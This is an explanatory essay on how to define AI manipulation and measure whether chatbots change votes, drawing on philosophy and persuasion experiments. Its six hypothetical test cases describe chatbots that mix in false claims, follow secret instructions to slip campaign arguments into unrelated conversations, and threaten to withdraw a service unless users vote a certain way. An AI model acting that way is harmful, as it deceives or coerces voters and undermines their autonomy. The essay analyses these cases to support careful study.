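# Defining and Measuring Manipulation by AI: How to Assess a Claim That It Changed How People Vote

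## What a claim of AI manipulation says

An artificial intelligence (AI) system manipulates people when it influences their beliefs, feelings or actions by means that work against their reasoning. Philosophers and legal scholars study how manipulation differs from ordinary persuasion, while social scientists run experiments to measure how much a message or a conversation changes people's minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI risks with over 100 expert contributors, estimates that hundreds of millions of people now encounter AI-generated content every day in chat assistants, on social media and in companion apps. This content can shape their opinions and choices.

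Elections are an obvious place to worry about such influence, and the worry often takes the form of a claim like this one:

"The chatbot made voters slightly more likely to vote for candidate A."

People who claim that a chatbot changed how people voted usually mean to accuse it of manipulation. Taken literally, the claim is only that people voted differently from how they would have without the chatbot. Campaign leaflets, televised debates and conversations with neighbours can all have the same effect. The claim is as broad as the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power as getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that this definition covers physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion alike.

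The claim doesn't specify which kinds of influence count as manipulation or how much influence is enough to matter. "Slightly" could mean one voter in a thousand or one in twenty. An assessment needs separate evidence for the kind of influence the chatbot had, which data on votes can't establish, and for the number of votes it changed, which a close reading of its messages can't establish.

### Basic terms

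*Influence* is any change that one party causes, by whatever means, in another's beliefs, feelings or actions. *Rational persuasion* is influence by reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. *Coercion* is influence by threats or force that leaves a person no acceptable alternative.

*Manipulation* has no agreed definition. As a first approximation, it is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people see as working against a person's reasoning. Without that last condition, the definition would cover much harmless behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for a date or an interview. Clothes chosen for one occasion are poor evidence of what someone is usually like, so dressing up is hardly rational persuasion, but it would be odd to call it manipulation.

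*Deception* is tricking a person into a false belief. It overlaps with manipulation, but the two are not the same, because nagging and peer pressure can be manipulative without creating a false belief.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the word *nudge* for a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to get people to make better decisions. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level is nudging. So is a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate because more patients will then agree to the operation. Philosophers disagree about whether nudges like these are manipulative.

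Their disagreement matters for chatbots because any answer has to put some facts first. Some defenders of nudges argue that if a choice must be framed somehow, picking the frame on purpose is not manipulative. The encyclopedia entry has a counterexample. Passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

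### Ambiguity and vagueness

A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning and vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as an example of ambiguity and "is bald" as an example of vagueness. Most words are both, and the two problems need different solutions, as the encyclopedia's *Vagueness* explains with the word "child". "Child" can mean somebody's offspring of any age or a young person, and speakers can remove that ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend. The meaning "young person" still has borderline cases. Speakers cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, but they can adopt eighteen as a cut-off for a special purpose and admit that this departs from ordinary usage.

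"Manipulation" is ambiguous in at least two ways that matter for elections. Noggle illustrates one of them with a story from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man, Smith, asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith then climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police talk him down, take him back and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight, which it does. Smith got his way with the police by changing what they believed, which Noggle calls psychological manipulation. The officer at the clinic knew what Smith was doing, but Smith still got his way by changing the situation, which Noggle calls situational manipulation.

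Both kinds of manipulation occur in politics. The "Daisy" advertisement of 1964 was psychological manipulation. It showed a small child counting petals just before a nuclear explosion, and insinuated that Barry Goldwater would start a nuclear war. Gerrymandering, the redrawing of electoral districts to favour one party, can change who wins without changing how anybody votes. The claim about the chatbot concerns psychological manipulation.

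The word also has a neutral sense and a disapproving one. Scientists manipulate variables, and the evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues have used "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence" between people. In everyday speech, the word normally implies disapproval. A researcher who follows Buss's usage could truthfully report that a chatbot manipulated voters after finding only that it affected them, and a newspaper reader would take this as an accusation. Both could be right about the facts, and they can clear up the confusion by saying which sense they mean.

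Even if "manipulation" is limited to psychological manipulation, in the disapproving sense, some cases remain borderline. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which a friend gets you to come to the pub, though you cannot afford it, by implying that you would be a bad friend if you refused. You might call that skilful persuasion, manipulation through guilt, or even coercion if you felt you had no choice.

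Muir and her colleagues then listed 42 techniques of influence in conversation and asked 164 people in the UK to judge how open each one was, how much choice it left, how well it would work and how much harm it would do. Participants also rated how persuasive, manipulative or coercive each technique seemed. The techniques formed a persuasive group and a manipulative-coercive group, but some fitted both, and individual judgements varied widely. Participants saw the persuasive techniques as more covert, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. The sample was modest and came from one country, and participants judged the techniques without being subjected to them. The study is still decent evidence that ordinary speakers do not share a dividing line between persuasion and manipulation that an assessor could apply.

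Manipulation is hard to define, partly because features such as pressure come in degrees and partly because it seems to involve a loose set of features. The philosopher Felicia Ackerman lists deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses among them, and argues that no single feature is necessary or sufficient. She calls this "combinatorial vagueness". Shlomo Cohen, who also thinks that no strict definition is possible, places influences on a continuum from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation, with no sharp boundary. Other philosophers do offer definitions, but disagree over whether the central feature is trickery, pressure or harm to a person's reasoning.

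Some cases look borderline only because evidence is missing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness, people may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but his body mass index may settle it. In other cases no evidence could settle the question, because the word's meaning is not precise enough. A dispute about whether a chatbot lied to voters is usually of the first kind, because somebody can check the transcripts. But people who have read the transcripts and agree on what the chatbot wrote and how voters responded may still disagree about whether one mild appeal to guilt was manipulation. More data will not resolve that disagreement, so they need to adopt a definition for the purpose at hand and say that they have done so.

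"Slightly" is vague as well. One more vote never seems to turn a slight influence into a large one, just as one more day never seems to turn a child into an adult. This raises the question of whether every cut-off is arbitrary.

### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

What manipulation is and when it is wrong are separate questions, though the answers constrain each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation calls them the identification question and the evaluation question. Few philosophers take the shortcut of answering both at once by defining manipulation as wrongful influence other than coercion. Allen Wood objects that a moral argument should identify facts that give us reason to condemn an act, and that a word with the condemnation built in cannot identify those facts.

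Most philosophers also doubt that manipulation is always wrong on balance. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, which seems justified. One common view is that manipulation is presumed wrong, but other considerations can defeat or outweigh that presumption.

A finding that the chatbot manipulated voters therefore does not by itself show that the campaign did wrong, although the campaign would have to justify its use of the chatbot. The chatbot could also have wronged voters without manipulating them, for example by coercing them. Someone who thinks that candidate A deserves to win may judge the chatbot less harshly, but should describe its methods in the same words as A's opponents would, because a good cause does not change what the chatbot did.

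### Six test cases

The following cases all fit the claim that a chatbot made voters slightly more likely to vote for A. (An assistant is a chatbot that people use for many everyday tasks.)

1. A labelled campaign chatbot, which tells users that it speaks for A's campaign, gives only true facts, all favouring A.
2. The same chatbot mixes in false claims.
3. A general assistant has secret instructions to slip arguments for A into conversations about other things.
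4. A labelled campaign chatbot works by guilt and fear.
5. An assistant's answers lean towards A, though nobody intended it.
6. An assistant threatens to withdraw a service the user depends on unless the user votes for A.

Suppose that in each of the six cases, 1,000 people use the chatbot and ten more of them vote for A than would have without it. The effect is the same in every case, so anyone who judges the cases differently must be judging how the chatbot influenced votes.

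Case 1 is the closest to rational persuasion, but it is one-sided, so whether it counts as manipulation is open to argument. The encyclopedia entry raises the worry that even accurate information can manipulate through the choice of what to include. Case 2 adds only false claims, so a person who accepts case 1 but objects to case 2 is objecting to the falsehoods. In case 3, every argument might be true and fair, but users have no reason to be on their guard as they would be with a campaign.

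The encyclopedia's list of tactics that people commonly call manipulative includes both guilt and fear, which appear in case 4. The entry adds that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they want to do is seriously immoral. Something similar seems to hold for fear, since a warning about a real danger can frighten a voter and still give them a good reason to vote a certain way. A case 4 chatbot could therefore be better or worse depending on whether the facts justify the fear.

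The encyclopedia entry describes an algorithm that tries out different versions of a digital platform and keeps those that increase a target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. Its designers chose the target but not the methods. In case 5 nobody chose the target either, so some accounts of manipulation would exclude it for lack of intention.

The threat in case 6 looks like coercion, but whether it is depends largely on the service. Users may have no acceptable alternative to complying if they would lose a tool they need for their job, while losing a picture generator would only be an annoyance. The encyclopedia lists a milder threat, to withdraw a friendship, as a manipulative tactic called emotional blackmail. A secret ballot would make the threat in case 6 hard to enforce, but a frightened user might comply anyway.

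### Where the International AI Safety Report draws the line

In their review of the evidence, Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding", and rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. They call the distinction contentious in practice because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence.

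Of the six cases, the description fits case 3 well and case 4 less easily, because a voter may notice the appeal to guilt, understand it fully and still give in. Case 5 involves no obvious goal, although Bengio and colleagues also describe content with unintended manipulative effects, such as the psychological dependence that some companion apps foster.

The size of an effect also reveals little about how it was produced, as the review's summary of experiments shows. Its table of estimates of models' "manipulation capabilities" includes work by Costello and colleagues, who had an AI system argue with 2,190 people about conspiracy theories they believed. Belief fell by 16.5 percentage points (a percentage point is the difference between, say, 50% and 51%), and the change persisted two months later. Bengio and colleagues describe this as arguably beneficial persuasion. The same table includes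 an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues with 8,221 people, in which AI-written propaganda shifted opinion by 21.2 points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. The experiments used different measures, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but neither figure shows whether the AI was correcting a false belief or spreading propaganda.

The uncertainty has practical consequences. Companies must define manipulative output before they can monitor their models for it. Bengio and colleagues think rules or training that limit manipulation will probably also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. As of February 2026, they found little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI was widespread outside the laboratory or that it worked better than what people write, though how much anyone finds will depend partly on the definition they use.

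### The order of an assessment

The assessor first states the claim as a quantity, specifying the voters, their contact with the chatbot, the comparison, and the difference in percentage points. The assessor then examines the chatbot's methods and classifies them as rational persuasion, manipulation or coercion. Borderline cases call for a working definition, which is adopted for one stated purpose and need not cover every ordinary use of the word.

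Experiments can then measure the effect. Applying the result to a real election is a separate step, because many voters will never open the chatbot and those who do will also hear from the other side. Researchers also use the working definition to decide which features to look for when they measure how manipulative the chatbot's messages were. Finally, the assessor compares the findings with a threshold, the level at which an influence counts as manipulative, harmful or important enough to act on. Both the definition and the threshold should be in writing before the results come in, because someone who chooses them afterwards can reach either verdict on almost any chatbot.

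## Stating the claim as a quantity

"The chatbot made voters slightly more likely to vote for candidate A" fits almost any result, so it is hard to see what evidence could refute it. A version that evidence could refute might read:

"Among registered voters whom A's campaign invited to chat with bot C about the election in its last week, the share who voted for A was at least one percentage point higher than it would have been if the campaign had invited them to chat with C about cooking."

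A claim stated as a quantity names a system, a group of voters, a comparison condition (what people receive in place of the influence under test), an outcome, a size and a date. Changing any of the six can change the answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had UK adults discuss political issues with chatbots and rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version, also called GPT-4o, moved it by 11.8. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, only 36% to 42% of the effect remained, so a claim that is true on the day of the chat may be false by polling day.

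"At least one point" describes the size of the effect better than "slightly" does. It is also better than "one point", because any exact figure is almost certain to be wrong. Experiments yield a range of plausible values. A range from 1.5 to 3 points would support the "at least one point" claim, a range from 0 to 0.6 would count against it, and a range from 0.2 to 2.4 would leave it open.

### One voter, two possible outcomes

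The phrase "than it would have been" carries the definition of an effect. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the standard version, which he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. Each voter *u* has two possible outcomes. Let Y_t(*u*) be 1 if the voter would choose A after the political chat and 0 if not, and let Y_c(*u*) be the same for the comparison condition. The effect of the chat on that voter is the difference:

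Y_t(*u*) − Y_c(*u*)

The chat's effect on a voter is 1 if they would vote for A only with the chat, 0 if they would do the same either way, and −1 if they would vote for A only without it.

Nobody can observe how the same voter would vote in the same election both with and without using the chatbot, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. In some settings, people get around this problem by making an assumption. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch did it, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. A similar assumption is harder to justify for voters, because their behavior is less predictable and each election happens only once. Even a voter who sincerely reports that the chatbot changed her mind is guessing how she would have voted without it.

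Researchers can estimate an average effect. If they assign people to the two conditions at random, the groups will differ only by chance beforehand, so each group's votes indicate how the other would have voted after the same chat. Suppose 510 of 1,000 people vote for A after the political chat and 500 of 1,000 after the chat about cooking. The estimated average effect is 51% minus 50%, or one percentage point.

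That average can result from very different effects on individuals. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) describes a doctor who expected a drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points. If 30% of patients survive without the drug and 55% with it, the drug may have saved 250 patients in every 1,000 and made no difference to the rest. It could also have saved 350 and killed 100, which gives the same average.

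A one-point rise in A's vote could likewise come about in several ways:

- Every voter's chance of choosing A rises from 50% to 51%.
- Ten voters in 1,000 switch to A and nobody else changes.
- Sixty voters in 1,000 switch to A and 50 switch away.

The totals of 510 and 500 can't distinguish these cases. They are consistent with anything from 1% to 50% of voters having moved towards A, and up to 49% having moved the other way. The election result is the same in every case, but the second involves only ten changed votes and the third involves 110. That difference matters to anyone who thinks each of those voters has a separate complaint.

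Researchers can narrow the possibilities by estimating the effect separately for different groups, such as older and younger voters. Gelman and colleagues estimate that measuring how an effect differs between groups can take 16 times as many participants as measuring the overall effect. They also warn against treating an average as a fixed property of the treatment, because "it depends on who is being averaged over". An experiment that recruits only undecided voters may find a large effect that would be smaller across the whole electorate.

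### Choosing the comparison

Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. "The effect of the chatbot" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what the voter would have had instead.

| Comparison condition | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No message | Does an invitation to chat about politics change votes at all, for whatever reason? |
| A chat on another subject | Does the political content change votes, beyond any effect of talking to an AI system? |
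| A leaflet making the same case | Does conversation add anything to the arguments? |
| A human campaigner | Would a campaign win more votes by replacing its canvassers with chatbots? |
| A rival chatbot | How differently would people vote if one side's chatbot reached them instead of the other's? |

The choice of comparison can change the size of an effect severalfold. In Hackenburg and colleagues' work, a conversation with GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, moved opinion by about 10.5 points compared with no persuasive conversation, but only 3.6 points more than a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Both figures are correct, but a newspaper that wants to know whether the chatbot influenced people needs the 10.5-point figure, while a campaign that already sends out leaflets needs the 3.6-point one.

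The baseline can also be a chatbot arguing for the other side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or one arguing for Donald Trump. Afterwards, the share who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher in the pro-Harris group than in the pro-Trump group. That gap includes both the support Harris gained in the first group and the support she lost in the second, so 3.1 points overstates the effect of the pro-Harris chatbot alone.

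Lin and colleagues also compared people's answers before and after the chat, and found that intended votes for Harris rose by 2.1 points in the pro-Harris group. This can replace the missing comparison with no chatbot only if people's answers would otherwise have stayed the same, and answers drift for other reasons. In a companion experiment in Poland, participants who began by rating their chance of voting at 100% gave slightly lower ratings, on average, after the chat. The researchers think the likely explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the second time. A person who starts at 100% can only stay there or fall. A randomly assigned group with a neutral chat would show how much of any change was this kind of drift.

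The best comparison depends on the decision it will inform. A regulator considering a ban on campaign chatbots should compare them with what voters would encounter under a ban. That might be leaflets, advertisements and phone calls from the same campaign, and it is unlikely to be no contact at all.

### Votes, turnout and warmth

"More likely to vote for A" runs together two decisions, whether to vote and whom to vote for. Suppose that 600 people out of 1,000 vote and divide equally between A and B. Ten people then change what they do:

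| What the ten people do | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's share | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from B to A | 310 | 290 | 51.7% | 20 |
| Vote for A instead of staying at home | 310 | 300 | 50.8% | 10 |
| Stay at home instead of voting for B | 300 | 290 | 50.8% | 10 |

In the last row, A gains a lead without any additional votes. A chatbot that discouraged B's supporters from voting could decide a close election even though the claim that it made people more likely to vote for A would be literally false. An assessor who measured only A's share of the vote could not tell the last two rows apart, though many people would think discouraging voters is much worse than encouraging them.

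Warmth towards a candidate is another separate quantity. Lin and colleagues' main measure was a scale from 0 (for Harris) to 100 (for Trump), and the two groups ended up 2.9 points apart on it. The same experiment produced the 3.1-point difference in intended votes for Harris, a 2.2-point difference in intended votes for Trump, and differences of a little over two points in how likely each candidate's supporters said they were to vote. The differences in likelihood of voting came mostly from people who were not already certain to vote.

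In the referee reports that *Nature* published with the study, under the title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee pointed out that a move from 100 to 98 on the scale is inconsequential, and asked how many people had switched sides. Two others, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, asked whether a score of 50 meant equal support for both candidates, equal dislike or a lack of interest. The researchers answered the first point with the vote-choice figures, which are more useful for a claim about votes but still measure only intentions. For ethical reasons, the team told participants before the election what the experiment had been about, hoping to avoid affecting real votes.

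Even a claim about "vote choice" may need to specify the ballot. In Poland, which elects its president in two rounds, the chatbot arguing for Karol Nawrocki raised intended first-round votes for him by 6.3 points compared with the chatbot arguing for his opponent. The same conversations produced a difference of 13.3 points when the question was about a run-off between the two men.

### Converting between units

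A rise in support from 50% to 51% is one percentage point, but it is a 2 percent increase, because one is 2 percent of 50. A one-point rise from 2% to 3% is a 50 percent increase. If A's support started at 50%, "the chatbot raised A's support by 2%" could therefore mean that it rose to 51% or to 52%. A report can avoid this confusion by giving the change in percentage points along with the starting level.

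Some researchers report odds ratios, as Google DeepMind's did in their study of manipulation by AI. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. An odds ratio of 1.5 multiplies the odds by 1.5. Here that gives 0.167, and converting back (odds divided by one plus odds) gives 14.3%. The same ratio does different things elsewhere on the scale:

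| Starting share | Share after an odds ratio of 1.5 | Rise in percentage points | Rise in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 | 43 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 20 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | 3 |

People did not become "50% more likely" to do anything in any of these rows, though readers often interpret an odds ratio of 1.5 that way. Converting the ratio into votes requires the starting share.

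To compare results from different scales, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. Lin and colleagues' regression results imply a standard deviation of roughly 41 points for candidate preference in the United States, so their 2.9-point effect is about 0.07 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the standard deviation is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 when half the voters choose A and 0.3 when a tenth do. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is five percentage points in the first case and three in the second. Expressing effects in this common unit doesn't establish that a shift in warmth of a given size produces an equal shift in votes.

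Points on an attitude scale are the easiest unit to misread, because they look like percentage points of the vote. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Suppose a shift of that size, rounded to four, is the average change on a scale from 0 (certain to prefer B) to 100 (certain to prefer A), and people vote for the candidate on their side of 50. If everyone moves from 5 to 9, no vote changes. If one person in ten moves from 30 to 70 and the rest stay where they are, A gains 10% of the voters. If everyone moves from 48 to 52, A gains all of them.

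The two units give the same number in one special case, when scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If everybody then moves up by four points, the people who cross the midpoint are those who started within four points below it, and they make up 4% of the total. Real electorates are often more divided. Evenly spread scores have a standard deviation of about 29, while the scores in Lin and colleagues' American sample had one near 41. Most people in that sample were therefore towards the ends of the scale, and few were close enough to the middle to cross it.

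Even so, the effects on the scale and on intended votes were nearly equal in that experiment, at 2.9 and 3.1 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that intended votes may have reflected two changes at once, with some opponents switching sides and some supporters deciding to turn out. Because the match comes from one experiment, it can't be used to convert scale points into votes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research, compares the chatbots' effect of 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale with an estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The vote-choice results make that comparison more reasonable than the mismatched units suggest, but it is still between what people said just after chatting with one of two rival bots and an estimate for advertising in general.

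### The persuasion rate

A campaign that reaches many people and convinces a small share of them can change as many votes as one that reaches fewer people and convinces a large share. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field evidence by two economists, adjusts for this with the persuasion rate, which estimates what percentage of the people who receive a message and are not already convinced change their behaviour. The survey counts both informative and non-informative messages as persuasion and excludes only payment and coercion, so a high rate is not evidence that the persuasion was *rational*.

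The formula is:

*f* = 100 × (y_T − y_C) ÷ (e_T − e_C) ÷ (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and comparison groups who do what the message urges, e_T and e_C are the shares who receive it, and y_0 is the share who would have done it without any message. Suppose that 52% of an invited group vote for A, against 50% of a comparison group. Of the invited group 60% open the chatbot, nobody in the comparison group does, and half of all voters would have chosen A anyway. Then:

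*f* = 100 × 0.02 ÷ 0.60 ÷ 0.50 ≈ 6.7%

Of every 1,000 invited voters, 600 open the chatbot. If they are typical, 300 of them already favour A, which leaves 300 to convince. The 20 extra votes are 6.7% of those 300.

The adjustment can bring scattered results together. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that access to Fox News raised the Republican vote share in American towns by 0.4 percentage points, that access to the independent channel NTV in Russia moved votes by 2.2 points, and that free subscriptions to *The Washington Post* moved them by 11.2 points in a Virginia experiment. The largest effect is 28 times the smallest. The persuasion rates are 11.6%, 10.2% and 20%, because the three treatments differed greatly in how many extra people they exposed. (The *Post* figure relies on what people said about their own votes.)

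The same adjustment can make a small change sound very large. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, letters urging people to vote raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the group received a letter and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. That rate measures how compelling the letter was, but whether the letter could have changed the result depends on the one-point rise in turnout.

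The economists Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee raise a more technical objection in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018). They define the true rate as the probability that a person acts after receiving the message, given that the same person would not have acted without it. They show that the usual formula need not equal this rate for any actual group of people. One reason is that the formula takes the effect from people who received the message because of the campaign, but the share already convinced from everybody. If 450 of the 600 people who opened the chatbot had been unconvinced, instead of 300, the true rate among them would be 4.4%, but the formula would still give 6.7%. The formula can even give an impossible result. If only 100 people in 1,000 open the chatbot, all of them unconvinced, and it wins over 80, the formula gives a persuasion rate of 160%. In the published version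 of the paper, Jun and Lee conclude that the usual formula often overstates the true rate.

The calculation also assumes that the message drives nobody away. In the earlier case, 60 of 1,000 voters switched to A and 50 switched away. If all 1,000 used the chatbot and half already favoured A, the formula gives 2%, but the chatbot won over 60 of the 500 who did not already favour A, or 12%.

Jun and Lee's remedy is to report the range of rates that the data allow. For the example with 52% and 50%, their method puts the rate for the whole electorate anywhere between 4% and 84%, even assuming that nobody moves away from A. The range is wide because 40% of the invited voters never opened the chatbot. The upper figure assumes that all of them oppose A but would have switched to A after a single chat. That is far-fetched, but the vote totals and the rate of use do not rule it out. The 6.7% is best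 read as an estimate for people who would accept such an invitation. It assumes that they were no easier or harder to convince than other voters and no more likely to favour A already.

Jun and Lee also offer a version that separates vote choice from turnout. It measures what fraction of the people who would otherwise have voted for someone else switch to A because of the message. If all 20 extra votes for A came from people who would have stayed at home, the ordinary persuasion rate would still be 6.7%, but this version would be zero.

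## Telling persuasion, manipulation and coercion apart

A chatbot could achieve a persuasion rate of 6.7% by reasoning with voters, tricking them or threatening them. In *Manipulation and Influence*, Dunstan (2023) illustrates the difference with a father who wants his son to go to bed. He tells the boy that he will be tired at school. When that fails, he promises ice cream for breakfast, which he does not intend to provide. Finally he threatens to ban television for a week, and the boy goes. Dunstan labels the three attempts persuasion, manipulation and coercion.

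Most philosophers would accept the first and last labels. They disagree about the ice cream example because some think a plain lie is not manipulation. They have proposed several tests for manipulation, and the same chatbot can count as manipulative on one test but not on another.

### Coercion and a person's options

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguishes coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which leaves the options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". A robber who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes takes away the option of walking home unhurt with them on. A shop assistant who flatters you into buying a pair takes away none of your options, but affects how you choose.

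Manipulation can be harder to resist than coercion. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) compares a robber who threatens you for your shoes with a rich man who likes toying with people and offers you a million dollars for them. You might well find the offer harder to refuse than the threat. Yet people normally call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative, and they regard only the sale to the rich man as valid. High compliance is therefore poor evidence of coercion, and an assessor has to look at what the chatbot threatened to do.

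Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes a case that poses a problem for Raz's distinction. Your partner wants to go on a family camping trip and you don't. As you discuss it, your partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and you can no longer refuse without disappointing them. Your partner has changed your options, as a coercer would, but this looks like manipulation. Barnhill distinguishes manipulating a person, which means getting them to respond badly, from manipulating a situation, which means changing the facts until the response you want is the right one. Raz's distinction still works for manipulating a person, which is what people usually accuse chatbots of doing.

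Writers also disagree about where pressure becomes coercion. Some draw the line where the pressure becomes irresistible, and others where responsibility for the act shifts to the person applying the pressure. Cohen sees no reason to expect the two lines to coincide. The psychiatrists Michael Kligman and Charles Culver ask whether the incentive is so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to refuse. Their test is the most practical for an assessor, because it is easier to find out what a user stood to lose than how irresistible the threat felt.

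We can't separate manipulation from coercion by looking at what happened to the voter. Both tend to harm people and reduce their autonomy, as Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation*. Manipulation can also leave its target better off. In one of Barnhill's cases, a nurse gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by flirting with him. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can even be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. So a voter's support for a candidate who will make her poorer does not by itself show that anyone manipulated her.

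### Bypassing reason

The most popular idea about manipulation is that it bypasses or damages a person's reasoning. Lawrence Stern's early definition was "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities" to get some result. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked the way people imagine. A message too brief to notice would make you buy a drink without involving your reasoning.

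Taken strictly, "bypassing" excludes almost everything people call manipulation. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has usually thought about it, often at length. If bypassing instead means using any influence other than reasons, nearly all speech would be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may tell smokers nothing new but are not obviously manipulative. Appeals to the Golden Rule ask people to imagine how they would feel on the receiving end. Cohen adds that tone of voice, which is not a reason, determines whether "Go on, do as you said!" is an order, a plea or a jibe.

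Defenders of the test can reply that emotions are often reasonable responses to the facts, so an appeal to emotion need not bypass reason. This seems right, but they must then say which emotional appeals are reasonable, which the test was supposed to settle.

The other half of Stern's formula, subverting reason, covers influence that engages people's reasoning and makes it go wrong, as when an advocate presents a correlation as proof of a cause. But Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people often reason well when someone nudges them, and that this raises a separate worry, because the designers of a nudge can count on people to guide themselves towards the designers' goals.

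### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in a way that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they say that online manipulation targets and exploits vulnerabilities in how a person makes decisions.

Defining manipulation as hidden influence would separate it neatly from persuasion and coercion, because a persuader needs the target to see the reasons and a coercer needs them to see the threat. The definition also explains why misdirection and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement) seem like clear examples of manipulation, since both fail once the target understands them.

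Nagging is the obvious difficulty. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Guilt trips can be just as open. In Barnhill's example, Janice has booked a trip to Brazil, and her father thinks she should save her money. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. The guilt trip can work even if Janice knows exactly what her father is doing.

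Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. That fits Janice's father, who talks about danger when his real objection is the expense, but not the teenager. It also doesn't fit the wife in one of Joel Rudinow's examples, who tries to seduce her husband out of going to his weekly poker game and admits it as soon as he accuses her.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes a bolder reply from Susser and colleagues, who classify open influence of this sort as either coercion or persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons. This protects the definition, but neither label fits what Janice's father did. He did not coerce her, because she could still have gone to Brazil, and calling his weekend of reproaches "persuasion" makes it sound better than it was.

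Jongepier and Klenk suggest a more modest defence. People may know in a general way that a website is manipulating them and still forget this while they are absorbed in using the site. This matters for labels on campaign chatbots, because a user who read "I speak for A's campaign" at the start may have stopped thinking about it by the tenth message.

### Failing to track reasons

Other philosophers keep the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason but do not require it to bypass reason or to be secret. Moti Gorin defines it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". In his full definition, which Cohen sets out, A manipulates B into doing something if and only if A influences B deliberately and without coercion, and one of these conditions holds:

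1. A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B has sufficient reason, but this is not what motivates A.
3. B's sufficient reason does motivate A, but A deliberately gets B to act for some other reason.
4. A uses means that do not reliably track reasons, such as background music or a well-chosen default setting.

The second condition is surprising because it means people can manipulate others with good arguments. Gorin supports it with the story of James, who will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques is convinced that life would not be worth living without God. James gives him the best arguments for atheism he can find, hoping that Jacques will kill himself. Jacques's reasoning works properly throughout, and he takes his own life.

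Gorin also describes a politician who finds that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, though she does not care about it herself. Jongepier and Klenk think this seems to be manipulation because she uses the voters purely as instruments. This verdict is less secure than the one about James, and it would also apply to a great many campaigns. Many people would say that these voters got a sound argument from an insincere candidate, and would ask only whether she kept her promises.

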